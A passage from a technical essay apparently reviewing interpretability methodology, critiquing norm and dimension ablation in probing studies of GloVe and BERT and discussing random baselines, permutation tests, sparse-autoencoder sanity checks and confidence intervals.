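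The first half of the rule is a sound test of whether the norm alone carries information about the label, meaning I(Y; r) > 0. The second half checks for a mistake in the set-up. If a probe still beat chance on vectors with neither the original norm nor the original direction, information about the labels must be coming from somewhere else, such as an error in the code.

The rule can't show whether the norm holds information that the direction lacks. Yet Klubička and Kelleher also conclude that the norm is a "separate information container" that can supplement the dimensions. Only norm ablation can test this claim, and they set those results aside.

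For GloVe, norm ablation lowered the score by 0.003 to 0.011 on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was bigram shift, where the original vectors did no better than chance. Klubička and Kelleher say these small, consistent drops probably come from how the noise interacts with GloVe's vectors rather than from lost information.

The paper's results mostly support its interpretation. On subject number, object number, tense, coordination inversion and odd man out, GloVe's norm had no detectable information of its own, yet replacing it with random lengths still lowered the score by 0.004 to 0.006. The norm could have mattered there only in combination with the direction, but noise from the random lengths more likely caused the drop. If so, BERT's scores should fall less, because its new lengths vary less than twofold, with a standard deviation of 17% of their average, while GloVe's vary over a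 fourfold range, with a standard deviation of 35%. BERT's scores did fall less, with no task losing more than about 0.004 and two rising slightly.

Noise may not explain the whole drop. In three of the four tasks where GloVe's norm carried information, scores fell by more than the 0.004 to 0.006 seen in the five comparison tasks. The fall was 0.009 for sentence length, 0.011 for tree depth and 0.007 for top constituents. The fourth task, word content, lost only 0.003, but its score was almost perfect to begin with. The excess in the other three might be information that only the norm held, or it might arise because those tasks have more classes than the comparison tasks.

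Because of redundancy, ablation can also miss information that the norm holds. On bigram shift, BERT's norm held some information, yet ablating it barely changed the score. Klubička and Kelleher are therefore right not to use norm ablation to decide whether the norm contains information. But the drop in score is still the relevant measure of what the norm adds, and it would be more useful if the noise did not itself lower the score.

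### The geometry of the noise

Dimension ablation is supposed to leave only the norm, but how easily a probe can detect the norm depends on the random coordinates. Klubička and Kelleher draw these from a range that is not centred on zero. For BERT, the range is −5.43 to 1.97, with a midpoint of −1.73, so about 73% of the random coordinates are negative. Because each coordinate is more likely to be negative than positive, the random vectors point in roughly similar directions.

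The cosine similarity between two such vectors measures how strong this tendency is. If the coordinates are independent, with mean m and variance σ², the dot product of two lists of d coordinates averages d·m², and the squared norm of each is close to d·(m² + σ²). The expected cosine is therefore about

m² / (m² + σ²)

Rescaling the vectors to their original norms doesn't change it. The variance of a uniform distribution is the square of its width divided by 12, which gives 4.55 for BERT and 2.75 for GloVe. The results are:

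- BERT: 3.00 / (3.00 + 4.55) ≈ 0.40
- GloVe: 0.107 / (0.107 + 2.75) ≈ 0.04

BERT's range is lopsided almost certainly because of the outlier dimension that Luo and colleagues found. That dimension's most extreme value sets the lower limit for all 768 dimensions. Which way the range leans depends on the copy of BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the outliers are positive in one published copy of BERT-base and negative in another.

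A shared direction makes the norm easier for a probe to recover. Suppose a probe adds up all the coordinates of an ablated vector. For BERT, with 768 independent uniform coordinates, the sum is about −17.5 times the norm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 times the norm, so it gives the norm to within about 3%. Vectors of length 9 and 10 have sums of around −157 and −175, give or take 5, so a probe can usually distinguish them.

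For GloVe vectors, which have 300 coordinates, the sum is about 3.3 times the norm, with a standard deviation of 0.95 times the norm, or a relative error of 28%. Vectors with norms of 4.5 and 5 have sums of around 15 and 17, with standard deviations of 4 to 5, so they are hard to tell apart by their sums.

The sum is roughly ten times more precise for BERT than for GloVe. GloVe's norms seem to vary more relative to their size, which offsets perhaps a factor of two of this difference, judging by the ranges. The probe could also do better than summing coordinates. A network with 100 hidden units can compute the absolute values of 50 coordinates exactly, and their total gives GloVe's norm to within about 8%. But the network has to learn this method from labels only weakly related to the norm, whereas a plain sum needs only equal weights.

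Klubička and Kelleher's test was therefore harder for GloVe's norm than for BERT's. GloVe's norm appears to contain nothing about subject number or tense, but this is weaker evidence than the same result for BERT. The sentence length comparison is safer, since GloVe's norm scored higher than BERT's (0.548 against 0.505) despite the harder test. On bigram shift, GloVe's original vectors were already at chance, so there was no sign of any information for the norm to hold. The odd man out result is less clear, because GloVe's original vectors scored 0.529 and the test could have missed a little information in the norm.

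The expected cosine could in principle take any value from 0 to 1. At 0, the random directions are evenly scattered, so any weighted sum of the coordinates is as likely to be positive as negative, and a linear probe can't read the norm. At 1, every vector has the same direction, and each nonzero coordinate is an exact multiple of the norm. Giving all the vectors one fixed direction would therefore be the cleanest form of dimension ablation. It would keep the number of dimensions, preserve exactly I(Y; r) of the information about Y, and treat both models alike.

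### Shuffling real norms and directions

Shuffling also avoids artificial ranges. For norm ablation, each sentence's vector keeps its direction but takes the length of another sentence's vector, chosen at random. For dimension ablation, it keeps its length but takes another sentence's direction. The borrowed part is unrelated to the receiving sentence's label, so the remaining information is the same as with random noise, I(Y; u) after norm ablation and I(Y; r) after dimension ablation.

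Shuffling the real norms would preserve their distribution exactly. Drawing norms uniformly changes it, because lengths near the extremes become as common as any others, and these extremes come from more than a million sentences. If most real norms lie well inside the range, shuffling would add less variation, and the noise alone should lower the probe's score less. Shuffling would therefore help settle whether GloVe's small drops are an artefact.

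Shuffling directions preserves their natural distribution, which is far from even. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the word vectors in almost all layers of BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine between two random words is close to 1. A few dimensions cause most of this similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five that contributed most in each layer, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of the models they studied. Shuffling leaves these dimensions in place. BERT's norm might still be easier to read than GloVe's after shuffling, but the difference would then come from the models' own vectors rather than the limits of a random draw.

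Shuffling can create vectors that a probe never saw in training, so the probe may fail even when no information about the label has been lost. In the earlier redundancy example, all singular sentences have the vector (3, 4), and all plural ones have (8, 6). Shuffling the norms turns about half of the singular vectors into (6, 8) and half of the plural ones into (4, 3), neither of which occurred before. Suppose a probe trained before the shuffle had learned to answer "plural" whenever the first coordinate was above 5.5. It would get all the new vectors wrong, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to about 50%. A new probe trained on the shuffled vectors could still score 100% by checking which coordinate is larger.

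Hooker and Mentch find this fault with shuffling a variable and then reusing the old model. If a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them mean little. They ran a simulation with ten variables, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. With neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), shuffling ranked those two above three others with exactly the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect. Methods that fitted a new model after the shuffle did not exaggerate the importance of the correlated pair.

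Another option is to restrict the shuffle, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) do in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They first transform each variable to follow a bell curve, then predict one variable from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. In their example with two strongly correlated variables, the new points stay within the region the real data occupy, while ordinary shuffling puts many far outside it.

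For norm ablation, this would mean predicting each vector's norm from its direction and shuffling the prediction errors across sentences. Each new norm would then depend only on the direction and an error from another sentence, so the information left after ablation would still be I(Y; u). The probe would see fewer strange combinations of norm and direction, but the method would need a good prediction of the norm from hundreds of coordinates.

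Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, shuffled real norms inside running language models. A model's attention mechanism computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key helps determine how much attention the first token pays to the second. A key with a larger norm makes its dot products larger in magnitude. Tao and colleagues exchanged key norms among 128 passages of 512 tokens, always between tokens in the same position. This preserves any differences in norm that depend on position and prevents a norm computed from later text from reaching an earlier token.

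In a small model with standard attention, the shuffle raised the average prediction loss by 0.188, so the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability (as a geometric average). Another model normalised its queries and keys, which made their overall lengths nearly equal. The shuffle therefore changed these lengths very little, and the loss rose by only 0.0001.

Each key consists of twelve parts, one for each attention head, and normalising the whole vector does not fix the lengths of the parts. When Tao and colleagues shuffled those twelve lengths separately, the normalised model's loss rose by 0.63. The lengths of a vector's parts can therefore carry information even when its overall norm is constant.

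Tao and colleagues did not retrain the models after shuffling, so the loss may have increased partly because shuffling created unfamiliar combinations of norm and direction, and not only because it removed information the models had been using.

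## What random baselines can and cannot rule out

A probe's score is informative only when compared with the score expected if the vectors contained no information about the property. Researchers estimate this baseline by randomising part of the experiment, and the part they randomise determines which rival explanation they can rule out.

| Baseline | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random predictions | The probe is guessing |
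| Random vectors with the real labels | The probe benefits from class imbalance or a lucky split |
| Real vectors with random labels | The probe has found a chance pattern or has memorised words |
| Untrained network | The information comes from the input or the architecture, not from training |
| Removal of a random direction | Any removal would have done the same damage |

### Random predictions and random vectors

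Klubička and Kelleher use random guessing and a probe trained on random vectors as baselines. Their accuracies can differ when one class is more common than the other. If 65% of subjects are singular, guessing with equal odds is right 50% of the time, but a probe trained on random vectors can learn to always answer "singular" and be right 65% of the time.

With AUC this difference disappears. All 40 of the averages that Klubička and Kelleher report for the two baselines lie between 0.498 and 0.501.

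Lucky splits are a greater risk when there are few examples. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) trained a probe on 100 hidden states of 8,192 numbers each. Such a probe fits its training data perfectly even when there is no signal, so Jalal-Kamali scored it only on held-out examples.

Klubička and Kelleher's condition that ablates both the dimensions and the norm leaves only random vectors, so it is a second random-vector baseline. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two are arguably identical. Agreement between them helps check the ablation code but gives no evidence about where GloVe or BERT holds information, because the score would fall to 0.5 after both ablations whatever the norm had contained.

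### Random labels

In a permutation test, a researcher keeps the vectors, shuffles the labels among them and repeats the whole procedure many times. If k of N shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Jalal-Kamali used this test on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, with 100 prompts that mildly conflicted with common values, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama answered 58 of them and asked a clarifying question for the other 42. The probe predicted which of the two Llama would do from the hidden state just before the response began. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.87. From layer 16 onwards, the real score was higher than the scores from all 200 shuffled runs, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005. Each shuffled run also repeated the choice of probe settings,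 so luck in that choice can't explain the result.

A permutation test shows that vectors and labels are related, but not why. The prompts that drew clarifying questions were also more ambiguous, and any competent model might encode that ambiguity. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. That probe reached 0.72, so only the gap of about 14 points between the two probes could reflect something specific to the larger model. Part of that gap might arise because the larger model represents the prompt in more detail.

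Simple word counts can also serve as a baseline. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) probed five models for the state of mind expressed in 636 sentences, scored from −5 (despair) to 5 (serenity). All five models beat all 200 shuffles, and linear probes explained between 63% and 79% of the variance in the scores. But counts of words and word pairs alone explained 44%.

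Shuffling labels example by example can't reveal whether a probe memorises words, because memorised labels don't help it predict the shuffled labels in new sentences. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to detect this kind of memorising. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so if "dog" has label 7 in the training sentences, it also has label 7 in the test sentences. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. If the gap is small, the probe may have learned a list of nouns and verbs rather than found a signal for them in the vectors. A simpler probe might then be better evidence, even if it is slightly less accurate.

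Klubička and Kelleher cite this work but run no control task. For subject number, the risk of memorisation is limited because the training and test sentences share no subject nouns, though other words recur. After dimension ablation, the probe can memorise almost nothing, since a vector's length alone can't identify the words in a sentence.

### Untrained networks

A probe can read a property from the vectors of an untrained network. In a BERT with random weights, each token has a random input embedding, but that embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. The average of a sentence's token vectors therefore still depends on which words occur, and a probe can learn that the embedding of "awful" goes with bad reviews. This is also why the encoder with random weights did so well on the word-content test of Conneau and colleagues.

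*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found meaningful activity in a dead salmon. It proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network and calculating a p-value from the results with the formula above. One experiment trained linear probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using averaged vectors from each layer of BERT-base, and compared them with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

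That result shows that a probe can beat chance using the words alone, so beating chance is little evidence here that training taught BERT about sentiment. But it doesn't rule out that training did. Each probe had only about 900 training sentences for 768 coordinates, and BERT's advantage over the untrained copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might well reveal a difference.

In the same comparison for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly above the untrained copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers.

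A researcher can also randomise only some of the weights. In a third experiment, on the small model Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. With these embeddings kept and the later layers given random weights, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The fully trained model did slightly better than its embeddings and, by the final layers, clearly better than the partly randomised copies. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the layers contribute to the effect of training, which randomising everything measures as a whole.

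Klubička and Kelleher have no untrained baseline, so their results can't show whether training put information into the norm. This matters most for sentence length in GloVe, because averaging more words can shorten a vector even if the word vectors are random.

### Removing a random direction

Some experiments remove one direction from a hidden state h. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the result is

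h − (h·v)v

Removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the loss of that particular direction or simply the disruption from changing the vector at all. The usual control is to remove a random direction instead.

After probing Llama, Jalal-Kamali computed a direction from half of the prompts by taking the average hidden state at layer 40 for those that drew a clarifying question and subtracting the average for those that didn't. Jalal-Kamali then removed this direction at all 80 layers while Llama responded to the other 50 prompts, and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped.

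| Clarifying questions, out of 50 | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

With the fitted direction removed, the model stopped asking a clarifying question on 14 prompts in the first half and started asking one on 2. In the second half, it stopped on 18 and started on none. The probability of changes this lopsided arising by chance is 0.004 for the first half and less than 0.00001 for the second. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky fit to one half.

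Removing the random direction altered the text of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, but hardly changed the number of clarifying questions. The control would have been weak evidence if it had left every response unchanged.

The control still has a weakness because the two removals may not be equally large, even though both directions have length 1. The amount removed depends on how far the hidden states extend along each direction. The variances along d perpendicular directions add up to the total variance, so a random direction accounts for 1/d of it on average, or 0.012% for Llama's 8,192 coordinates. A direction fitted to separate two groups usually accounts for more. The altered texts don't show that the removals were equally large, since a tiny disturbance can change one word and thereby everything after it.

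Zhao found that the directions fitted to the state-of-mind scores accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, while random directions accounted for 0.05% to 0.26% on average, which matches 1/d for vectors with d dimensions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose vectors had the most dimensions, the fitted direction accounted for about a hundred times as much variance as a typical random one. Random directions therefore become a weaker control as the number of dimensions grows.

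Zhao also removed directions fitted to shuffled scores. In one model, BGE-large, removing the real direction and retraining the probe cut the explained variance from 79% to 50%, while removing a shuffled-score direction left it at 79%. But the shuffled-score directions accounted for much less variance than the real ones. A stricter control would remove a direction that is unrelated to the property but accounts for as much variance as the fitted one.

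### When a different random vector reverses the result

A dispute over sparse autoencoders shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on the type of random vector used as a baseline. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions selected from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary corresponds to a concept the model uses. The rebuilt vector always differs somewhat from the original.

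In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced hidden states in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. The predictions changed far more than when he substituted random points at the same distance from the original states. This seemed to show that SAEs make particularly harmful errors and lose something the model needs.

Gurnee's random points were isotropic, meaning equally likely to lie in any direction from the original. But hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have 100 coordinates, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1. On average, the first coordinate accounts for 1% of the squared length of an isotropic random vector, but about a third of the squared length of a random vector with the same variances as the hidden states. If the model's output depends mainly on the first coordinate,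 the isotropic vector will barely change it.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states, so their coordinates had the same averages, spreads and correlations. They then moved each hidden state towards one of these vectors. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that this baseline is flawed because moving towards another vector also removes part of the original. For example, the point halfway from (3, 4) to (5, 0) is (4, 2), which is half of (3, 4) plus half of (5, 0). In their tests on about 2 million tokens, such moves changed GPT-2's predictions more than moves of the same length that left the original intact.

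Lee and Heimersheim instead moved hidden states along the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors, or between two real hidden states from elsewhere in the text. These moves generally had an effect much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the gap varied considerably between layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) summarise the two follow-ups in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* as showing that the effect disappears, which fits layer 6 better than the network as a whole.

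Besides making SAEs' errors look worse than they were, the isotropic baseline had made their dictionaries look better. Moving a hidden state along a direction from an SAE's dictionary always changed the predictions more than moving it in an isotropic random direction, which suggested that SAEs had found directions the model uses. Compared with the new covariance-matched baseline, some SAEs' directions had a larger effect and other SAEs' directions had a smaller one.

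An isotropic vector is the right baseline for testing whether an SAE's error is worse than an arbitrary error of the same size. A covariance-matched vector tests whether it is worse than an error that resembles the ordinary variation between hidden states. The SAE's error could be worse than an isotropic vector only because it stays within the directions in which hidden states normally vary, so the second comparison is needed before blaming the SAE for anything more.

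### Random dictionaries and untrained transformers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied random baselines to the SAEs themselves in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training SAEs whose dictionaries were partly or wholly random. The table gives their results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 directions. "Probing" is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from the single best dictionary entry, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures how well one can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

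| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Trained, but within cosine 0.8 of a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Trained, but within cosine 0.95 of a random start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Random and fixed, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Random and fixed, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but only by taking the best baseline for each measure. The strong results for explained variance and editing come from a dictionary that is only partly random, because training could move each entry as far as a cosine of 0.8 from its random start. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. They calculate that such an entry has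 practically no chance of lining up fully with a given concept. But it could still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with one, since a random starting direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any concept. Even the limit of 0.95, which allows a learned component of only 0.31, raised the explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691.

The fixed dictionaries are the cleaner baseline. Fully trained SAEs clearly beat them on explained variance and editing, but only narrowly on probing. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with any concept by chance, so a good probing score from one entry is weak evidence that the SAE has learned that concept. Across two models, three layers and all the baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With only three training runs per condition,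 the remaining comparisons can't establish that the SAEs and the baselines are equally good.

The type of random vector matters here too, and no type was always harder to beat. Covariance matching increased explained variance for the fixed dictionaries, but reduced it from 0.475 to 0.112 when Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder, the part of the SAE that decides which dictionary entries to use.

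*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model rather than the SAE. SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often rebuilt hidden states about as well as SAEs trained on the real models, and their dictionary entries were about as easy for an automatic system to describe. One likely reason is that an untrained model still gives each token its own vector, so an entry can respond to a single word and be very easy to describe. The paper recommends measuring how abstract the entries are as well as running randomised baselines.

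Another test of an SAE is whether retraining it from a different random start produces a similar dictionary. Even random dictionaries score above zero on this test, because each entry is matched to the closest of many entries in the other dictionary. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every similarity score with the score for random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, SAEs could appear fully trained by their reconstruction error while their dictionaries' similarity scores were within 1.5% of the random level.

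### What the confidence intervals cover

Klubička and Kelleher compute each 99% interval from 50 runs on the same test sentences. The intervals therefore cover variation from the noise and the probe's starting weights, but generally not from the choice of test sentences.

The size of this luck is easy to estimate for a probe with no information. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative test sentences, the standard deviation of its AUC is

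√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

With 5,000 test sentences in each class, the AUC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.0058. Random vectors are a special case because the test sentences get new random scores in every run, so the chance variation averages out across runs. The 99% interval for an average of 50 runs should then be about ±0.0022, and the reported intervals on the two-class tasks are between ±0.0019 and ±0.0024.

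When the vectors keep real information, averaging over the 50 runs doesn't remove the effect of which sentences are in the test set, because unusually easy sentences raise the score in every run. BERT's original vectors scored 0.907 on subject number, with a reported interval of ±0.0008. Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.008, ten times as wide, from the choice of 10,000 test sentences alone. This uncertainty affects comparisons between conditions much less, because a sentence that is easy before norm ablation will usually be easy afterwards.

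The sentence-length result for BERT's norm is borderline. Klubička and Kelleher treat two scores as different if their intervals don't overlap, and by that rule the norm's score of 0.5047 ± 0.0008 is above chance. It is also higher than the 0.5040 ± 0.0011 that they take as evidence that GloVe's norm encodes word content.

The figure of 0.0058 doesn't apply directly to sentence length, which has six classes. Judging by the intervals reported for conditions without information, the equivalent for this task is between 0.001 and 0.003. An excess of 0.0047 is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the test sentences, though the interval of ±0.0008 makes the result look more certain than it is. The correlation of −0.10 between BERT's norm and sentence length is better evidence, because it is about ten times what chance would typically produce in 10,000 sentences.

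The non-overlap rule can also miss real differences. Two 99% intervals of equal width are separate only when the scores differ by at least 3.6 standard errors of the difference, whereas an ordinary test at the 99% level requires 2.6. The stricter threshold guards against false positives across 20 combinations of model and task, but overlapping intervals don't show that two scores are the same.

On coordination inversion, the task of detecting swapped clauses, a probe given only BERT's norm scored 0.5049 ± 0.0021, and one given random vectors scored 0.5014 ± 0.0019. Klubička and Kelleher count this as no information because the intervals overlap slightly, but the scores differ by 3.3 standard errors. The random-vector average is a noisy estimate of 0.5, the known value for a probe without information, and the norm's interval excludes 0.5. The excess of 0.0049 could still come from the choice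 of test sentences, although the norm's correlation of −0.06 with the label suggests a weak signal.

Resampling the test sentences would help to settle such cases without training more probes. A researcher saves the probes' outputs from all 50 runs, draws 10,000 sentences from the test set with replacement, and recomputes the average AUC. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 99% of the averages form an interval that reflects variation from the choice of sentences. To compare two conditions, the researcher uses the same draw for both and records the difference, so that the variation they share cancels. If the runs are also drawn at random, the interval includes variation from noise and starting weights.

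If sentences from the same book resemble one another, the researcher should draw whole books instead of single sentences. The training sentences are also the same in all 50 runs, so measuring their influence would require retraining the probes on resampled training sets.

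## Deleting some dimensions, compared with losing the norm

Dimension deletion removes coordinates from a vector instead of replacing them with noise. Deleting the last coordinate of (3, 4, 12) leaves (3, 4), which also reduces the probe's inputs from three to two and the norm from 13 to 5. Any of these changes could lower the probe's score.

The effect on the norm depends on which coordinates are deleted. Deleting a random half of them halves the squared norm on average, so the norm falls to about 71% of its old value. In the earlier example of a BERT vector with norm 9, deleting only the outlier of −5 lowers the norm to √(81 − 25) ≈ 7.5. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length 1 stops these changes in norm from affecting the result. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) cut the embeddings of five patent-search models to 512 dimensions and rescaled them this way. The embeddings kept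 94% to 98% of their full retrieval score.

### Arbitrary, random and chosen subsets

A researcher can delete a fixed but arbitrary part of the vector, such as its first half, a random subset of dimensions, or every dimension outside a set chosen for its usefulness. An arbitrary half might happen to contain the important dimensions. Repeating the random deletion with different subsets shows how much the score depends on which dimensions are deleted. Only the test with a chosen set can support a claim that particular dimensions hold a property.

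Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced the search for such sets under the name "dimension selection". BERT's 768 dimensions form 294,528 pairs and far more sets of 35, so instead of testing every set, the researchers start with the single best dimension and repeatedly add whichever one helps most. With an ordinary neural probe, choosing 50 dimensions this way would require training about 38,400 networks.

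Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used a probe that needs training only once. It describes each class, such as past-tense verbs, by a multidimensional bell curve with an average for every dimension and a covariance for every pair. The probe for dimensions 4 and 90 uses just the averages and covariances for those two. They fitted the curves on training data, chose dimensions on validation data and scored them on test data, so a lucky choice could not inflate the final score. For the grammatical properties they tested, fastText needed about 10 dimensions and BERT needed 35. Real embeddings don't follow bell curves exactly, so the method can underrate dimensions with unusual distributions.

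How well a probe scores on a chosen set of dimensions depends on both the set and the probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested each of two probes with rankings of the dimensions from several methods, the same rankings reversed, and a random ranking. They ran 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half, every method's ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. A fair test of a chosen set therefore uses the same probe on the chosen dimensions and on random sets of the same size.

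A small set of dimensions can also work because nearly every dimension carries the property. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, fine-tuned BERT on eight language tasks, then gave its final classifier only two or three of the 768 dimensions. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the pair that did best on validation data scored 94.2% on test data, compared with 94.8% for all 768 dimensions. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best pair scored 75.1%, compared with 83.2% for all 768.

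For sentiment, the best of 75 random triples reached 94.3%. There are 75 million possible triples, so good ones must be common, and BERT can't be storing sentiment in any particular one. Fine-tuning probably spread the answer across many dimensions. When Fukuhata and Kano froze BERT's original layers and trained only a new classifier on top, it scored 78.4% on sentiment with every dimension available.

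### The taxonomic study

Klubička and Kelleher used both noise and deletion in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*. Their probe took the vectors of two words, joined end to end into 600 numbers, and predicted whether the first word was the more general one. In the pair "north" and "direction", for example, "direction" is more general. The pairs came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. Each pair appeared in both orders, which balanced the classes. There were 443,494 training examples and 50,000 test examples. No pair appeared in both sets, but individual words could.

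They compared four sets of embeddings. Two were standard "thematic" embeddings, which reflect how words occur together in ordinary text. The word2vec set was trained on 100 billion tokens of news, and the GloVe set on 840 billion tokens from the web. The other two sets were "taxonomic". For these, a program took random walks through WordNet and recorded the words along the way, and word2vec and GloVe were trained on the resulting 9 million tokens.

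The table gives average AUCs over 50 runs. Each deletion figure averages two results, one for each half or each word.

| Condition | Thematic word2vec | Taxonomic word2vec | Thematic GloVe | Taxonomic GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.882 |
| Norm ablated | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.844 |
| Dimensions ablated (only the norm survives) | 0.504 | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.662 |
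| Both ablated | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Half of each word's dimensions deleted | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.873 |
| One whole word deleted | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.841 |

The norm of taxonomic GloVe scored 0.662 and carried far more information than any norm in the sentence experiments, where the best score was 0.556. Each pair appears in both orders, so the length of the whole 600-number vector can't show which word is more general. The information must come from the separate lengths of the two word vectors. In taxonomic GloVe, the median norm was 2.67 for the more general words and 2.03 for the more specific ones. In thematic GloVe, the two medians differed by only 0.02.

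The score of 0.662 probably understates how much information the norm holds. For taxonomic GloVe, Klubička and Kelleher drew the random coordinates from a range of −1.39 to 1.39. That range is centred on zero, which makes the norm hard to recover, as with GloVe's sentence vectors. A probe given only the two norms would measure their information directly.

Klubička and Kelleher ran the deletions to check their dataset. Some words are usually the general member of a pair and others usually the specific one, so a probe might learn each word's typical role and ignore the other word. When they deleted one word's vector, the AUC was still about 0.85. When they deleted half of each word's vector instead, the probe again had 300 inputs, but its AUC was higher, between 0.873 and 0.915. They concluded that the probe was inferring a relationship between the words.

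### Was losing the norm worse than losing half the dimensions?

In taxonomic GloVe, ablating the norm reduced the AUC to 0.844, while deleting half of each word's dimensions reduced it only to 0.873. Klubička and Kelleher took this as a strong sign that the norm encodes information "not at all available in the dimensions". That can't be literally true, since the coordinates determine the norm. They may mean that the norm adds information to what the direction provides, or I(Y; r | u) > 0 in the earlier notation. This may well be true, but the comparison with deletion is poor evidence for it.

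One problem with deleting half of a vector's dimensions is that the other half still carries most of the information about its norm. Suppose that a word's 300 coordinates are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The squares of any 150 of them then add up to about half the squared norm, so multiplying the half-vector's norm by √2 gives the full norm to within about 4%. Real coordinates are less even, so the error would be larger. But the median norms of general and specific words in taxonomic GloVe differ by about 30%, and a 4% error would hide little of that difference.

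Norm ablation also adds noise. The new lengths for taxonomic GloVe ranged from 0.0167 to 6.31, so one word's vector could end up nearly 400 times as long as another's.

Thematic GloVe shows that this comparison can mislead. Its norm alone scored 0.500, which is chance, yet ablating the norm reduced the AUC from 0.933 to 0.911. That did slightly more damage than deleting the first half (0.912) or the second half (0.918) of each word's dimensions, although Klubička and Kelleher describe taxonomic GloVe as the only case in which norm ablation did more damage than deletion. Unless thematic GloVe's norm matters only in combination with the direction, noise must have caused its drop of 0.022. Noise could then also explain much of the drop of 0.039 in taxonomic GloVe, whose random lengths varied more relative to their average.

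A fairer comparison would keep the probe's inputs the same size and avoid rescaling. One could divide each word's vector by its norm and give the probe 602 inputs: the 600 coordinates of the two directions, plus the two norms. Three probes would then be enough:

1. One receives the real directions and the real norms.
2. One receives the real directions, but norms from another pair chosen at random.
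3. One receives the real norms, but half of each word's direction coordinates come from another pair chosen at random.

The gap between probes 1 and 2 estimates what the norms add to the directions. The gap between probes 1 and 3 estimates what half of the direction coordinates add to everything else. If the first gap were larger, it would suggest that losing the norms lowers probe performance more than losing half the coordinates does.

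### What a small drop says about redundancy

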